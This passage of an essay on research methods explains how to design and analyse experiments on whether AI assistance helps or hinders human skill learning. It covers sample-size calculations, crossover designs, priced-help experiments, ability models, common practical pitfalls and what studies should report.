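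Few schools have 3,136 trainees, but adjusting for baseline test scores can reduce the number required. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half, from 392 to 200 per group.

Dropout also increases the number of people a study has to recruit. In Trattner's experiment, 474 of 552 people came back after about eight days. If the nursing school expects 80% to return after six weeks, it has to recruit 250 people per group to end up with 200.

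Assigning whole classes instead of individuals requires many more people, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 20 trainees per class and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so a study that would need 784 people needs about 2,270. This problem affects the Turkish experiment, which assigned about fifty classes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that the evidence for the experiment's loss with GPT Base depends on how the analysis allows for the small number of classes.

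A school that finds no significant loss can claim that the AI does no harm only if it decided in advance how large a loss it would accept and the plausible range lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, a study needs about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within it when there is no true difference. Trattner's experiment compared an AI that gave its verdict first with one that showed evidence first, and could neither establish a difference between them nor show that they were within five percentage points of each other. The odds of a correct answer eight days later were 0.79 times as high with evidence first (interval 0.62 to 1.00).

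### Testing each person both ways

The school could test far fewer trainees by having each one do half of the test with AI and half without, as in crossover drug trials. In *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, Brysbaert (2019) calculates that detecting an effect size of 0.4 between two conditions takes just over 50 people if everyone does both. Studies that also compare separate groups or look for interactions need 100, 200 or more.

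Testing each person both with and without AI reduces the number of people needed by even more when the effect is small. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, detecting an assistance gap of 0.2 takes about 118 people, compared with 784 in separate groups. To find out whether practice changes how much AI helps, the school would calculate each trainee's gain from AI and compare the average gain between the practice groups. That takes about 470 people instead of 3,136.

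Measuring the lasting gain still requires comparing different people, because each trainee either has practised with AI or hasn't. But every trainee is now tested without AI, so 784 trainees are enough instead of 1,568.

The drawback is that the order of the two halves can affect the scores. In Trattner's experiment, people judged four claims with AI and then four without. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% after the verdict-first AI was removed and from 92.1% to 64.3% after the evidence-first one was. The AI always gave the right answer, so losing it probably explains much of the fall. But people were also further into the session when they worked without it, and Trattner says the design can't separate these two explanations.

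Reversing the order for half the people solves part of this problem. If AI adds 20 points and tiredness takes 5 points off the second score, the gap between scores will be 25 points for people who have AI first and 15 for people who have it second, and the average is the correct 20. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) had each participant do one programming task with AI and one without, and varied the order of both the tasks and the help so that neither an easier task nor a later one would favor the AI.

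As with carry-over in a crossover trial, this doesn't work if the two orders have different effects, for instance because people who start with AI are discouraged by losing it. Researchers can check for this by looking only at the first half of the test, before anyone switches. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which people did the same task three times: unassisted, with paper instructions and with an AI agent. The study used all six possible orders. The researchers looked at first attempts as well as repeated ones, since a recipe is usually easier the second time.

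The nursing school could also give everyone the half without AI first. Anything the trainees picked up from the AI during the test would then not affect the measure of lasting gain, but Trattner's problem would return for the assistance gap. I would choose this order if the lasting gain were the main question.

### An experiment that put a price on help

The combined design shows the effect of having an AI, but not the effect of using it a lot. Researchers can't force someone to need help, but they can make help easier or harder to get. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. In each puzzle, people used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked without AI for about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes, and then worked without AI again.

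Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise without AI, with cheap help or with expensive help. A solved puzzle earned 15 cents during practice. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and cost about 1.5 cents in the cheap group and 2.7 cents in the expensive group. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, so differences in the quality of its advice couldn't affect the result. The analysis covers 124 of the 150 people recruited.

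| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average requests for help | None | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the final phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The pattern suggests that cheap help led people to ask more and learn less, but most of the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues used one-sided tests and counted p-values below 0.10 as significant. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.14 for the difference in requests and 0.20 for the difference in improvement between the cheap-help and no-AI groups. With about 42 people per group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

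The best evidence is the time people took in the final phase, when everyone worked alone. The cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-AI group (interval roughly 4 to 35) and was no more accurate. One weakness is that Wu and colleagues excluded eight people whose reports of their AI use didn't match the records. Only people with access to AI reported their use, so this rule couldn't remove anyone from the no-AI group.

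### Why heavy users can't simply be compared with light users

People who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final phase, and people who hadn't placed 3.86. Asking for help may not have caused this difference of 0.44 objects per minute. Of the 82 people with access to the AI, 33 never used it, and like the people who ignored the AI in the fraction experiment, they may have been better at the task to begin with. If the keenest students used AI most, the same comparison would make AI look better than it is.

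Adjusting for the baseline test helps only with differences that the test measured, so it can't correct for someone who gets bored or who discovers a good method ten minutes into practice and no longer needs help.

The random prices allow a fairer estimate. The cheap-help group made about 3.3 more requests than the expensive-help group and improved by 0.34 fewer objects per minute, or about 0.1 fewer for each extra request. This *instrumental variable* estimate assumes that price affects learning only through the number of requests, which is doubtful here because a higher price may also make people think for longer before they ask. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the groups didn't clearly differ in how many requests they made. But the method is promising for a larger study.

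### Estimating a hidden ability

Eight minutes of puzzles give only a rough idea of how able someone is. One person may work slowly and carefully while another makes quick guesses. Wu and colleagues therefore treated ability as something hidden that affects both accuracy and speed. In their model, a person's initial ability is θ₁, and

accuracy = average + θ₁ + noise

log of time per puzzle = average − θ₁ + noise

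The same equations apply in the final phase, with ability θ₃ = θ₁ + δ, where δ is the change in skill. The model relates δ to initial ability and to *solo share*, the fraction of time on a practice puzzle that a person spent working before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. The model is *Bayesian*, so it starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and updates that range using the data. This gives a range of likely values for each person's change in skill, which reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky score for real ability.

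Nearly everyone seemed to improve. People with a higher solo share improved more, with a coefficient of 0.125 (95% credible interval 0.002 to 0.246). Each additional minute of independent work during the 20 minutes of practice was associated with an estimated 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. The number of requests had no relation to improvement after adjusting for initial ability.

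Wu and colleagues conclude that independent reasoning matters more than how often people ask for help. This is plausible, but they say the relation may not be causal, and it could easily run the other way. Someone who learns quickly will finish more puzzles without asking, and each of those puzzles has a solo share of 100% in the model. When Wu and colleagues added the price groups to the model, the interval for solo share widened to include zero. The model also predicted final scores only slightly better with solo share than with the number of requests.

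Their other finding is more useful for designing studies. They predicted each person's speed in the final phase, in correct objects per minute, from their speed during practice. The prediction was too high by 0.22 for people who had used AI and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. Errors in this kind of prediction must balance out across the whole sample, so the important figure is the difference between the groups, about 0.37. Among people who were equally fast during practice, those who had used AI were roughly 10% slower on their own. A teacher or employer who sees only assisted work will therefore tend to overrate the people who had the most help.

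### What goes wrong in practice

The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 described several problems that can arise even in a well-designed study. One is that the AI can change during the study. An expert working on a cybersecurity trial noticed that the model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the result reflects a mixture of both versions of the model.

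The combined design is especially sensitive to AI updates between practice and testing. Trainees who had learned how one version behaves would take the test with another, so they would appear to have learned less about using AI than they had. The experts suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. A school could also download a model and run it itself.

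Another common problem is that people in the control group use AI anyway. In a drug trial, one expert noted, people without the drug usually can't get it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, about a quarter of the control group broke the rules. If a quarter of a control group gets the full effect of AI, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations appears as only 0.15, and the study needs about 1,390 people instead of 784 to detect it.

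The experts' remedies include restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty at the end in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Some also suggest removing people who broke the rules, but that risks the same bias as the uneven exclusions in the first fraction experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in the group they were assigned to. As a further check, researchers can estimate the effect on people who followed the rules.

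Participants can also pass on what they learn. A trainee who discovers a good way to calculate doses with the AI may show it to a friend in the textbook group. Separating the groups or assigning whole classes reduces this sharing but creates the sample-size problem described above. Paying people for good scores makes them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

People's skill with AI varies and keeps changing too. The experts suggest measuring it before the study, balancing the groups on it, or giving everyone a short introduction. An introduction makes the groups more alike, but it also makes them less like the many real users who never get one. During a long study, trainees in the textbook group will also be using AI outside the study. By the time of the retention test, they may have learned some of the material with AI, so researchers should ask everyone what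 they used in the meantime.

One expert pointed out that safety researchers often want to know how much a model could help once people have had years to get good at using AI. A trial with today's users can't measure that, however well it controls for their skill.

### Stricter statistics or better descriptions?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for addressing such problems, including choosing one main outcome in advance, registering plans publicly, and reporting effect sizes with intervals. The most demanding guideline is that new claims about the effects of AI should have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because early false results could mislead a young field in which researchers have many ways to analyse the same data.

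This threshold requires much larger trials. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 666 people per group instead of 392. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate, which would take about 590 people in all for 0.3 and 330 for 0.4. A trial with 110 people, the median among those that Paskov and colleagues discussed, would pass the threshold only if it observed an effect of at least 0.54. If the true effect were smaller, any result that passed would overestimate it.

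Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, participants tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein related to insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without completed all the steps on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had completed them, though a chemical test confirmed the protein for only three with AI and two without.

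If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the first attempt would still appear by chance about half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. So they don't see a bigger sample as the main solution, and would rather record in detail what people do, what mistakes they make and how they use the AI.

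Such a record can show why people failed, which a success rate can't. In early trials, they observed that a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This suggests what developers could change to help legitimate users or hinder dangerous ones. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing a task into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the part before. This would avoid the problem in the Active Site trial, where an early lead could carry over to every later step.

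Their argument against hypothesis tests is less convincing. Studies assign people at random because people differ, and large differences call for more participants rather than for giving up on the comparison. Their rule for sample size doesn't solve the problem. It sets the size of the AI group at one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance means 100 people. This is meant to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time, but 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing even one, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Without a similar number of people in the control group, nobody could say whether the AI had caused a success.

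The two approaches are more compatible than they seem, since the 33 guidelines also call for interviews and screen recordings to explain the numbers. A small descriptive pilot is a good way to find out which steps are hard and which measurements work before starting an expensive trial.

The 0.005 threshold makes sense for a school or company that would spend money on an AI because of a positive result, but it doesn't suit every decision. In a safety test, missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm. In a trial of 784 people, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 from 80% to about 50%. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should pay less attention to whether the result passes either threshold and more to the top of the interval, which shows how large the uplift could plausibly be.

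### What a study should report

- Who took part, how well they could do the task beforehand, and how much they had used AI.
- Which version of the AI they used, with what settings, and whether it changed.
- What each group did during practice, for how long, and how much benefit it expected.
- For every score, whether people had AI during practice and during the test, and whether they could use notes or the internet.
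- The average, spread and number of people in each group, as well as the differences between groups.
- How long after practice each test took place, and how many people in each group came back for it.
- How the test problems differed from the practice problems, and how the AI scored on them alone.
- How many people used AI when they weren't supposed to, with results for everyone as originally assigned.
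- Which comparison the researchers chose as the main one before they saw the data, the smallest effect they would care about, and the interval around their estimate.
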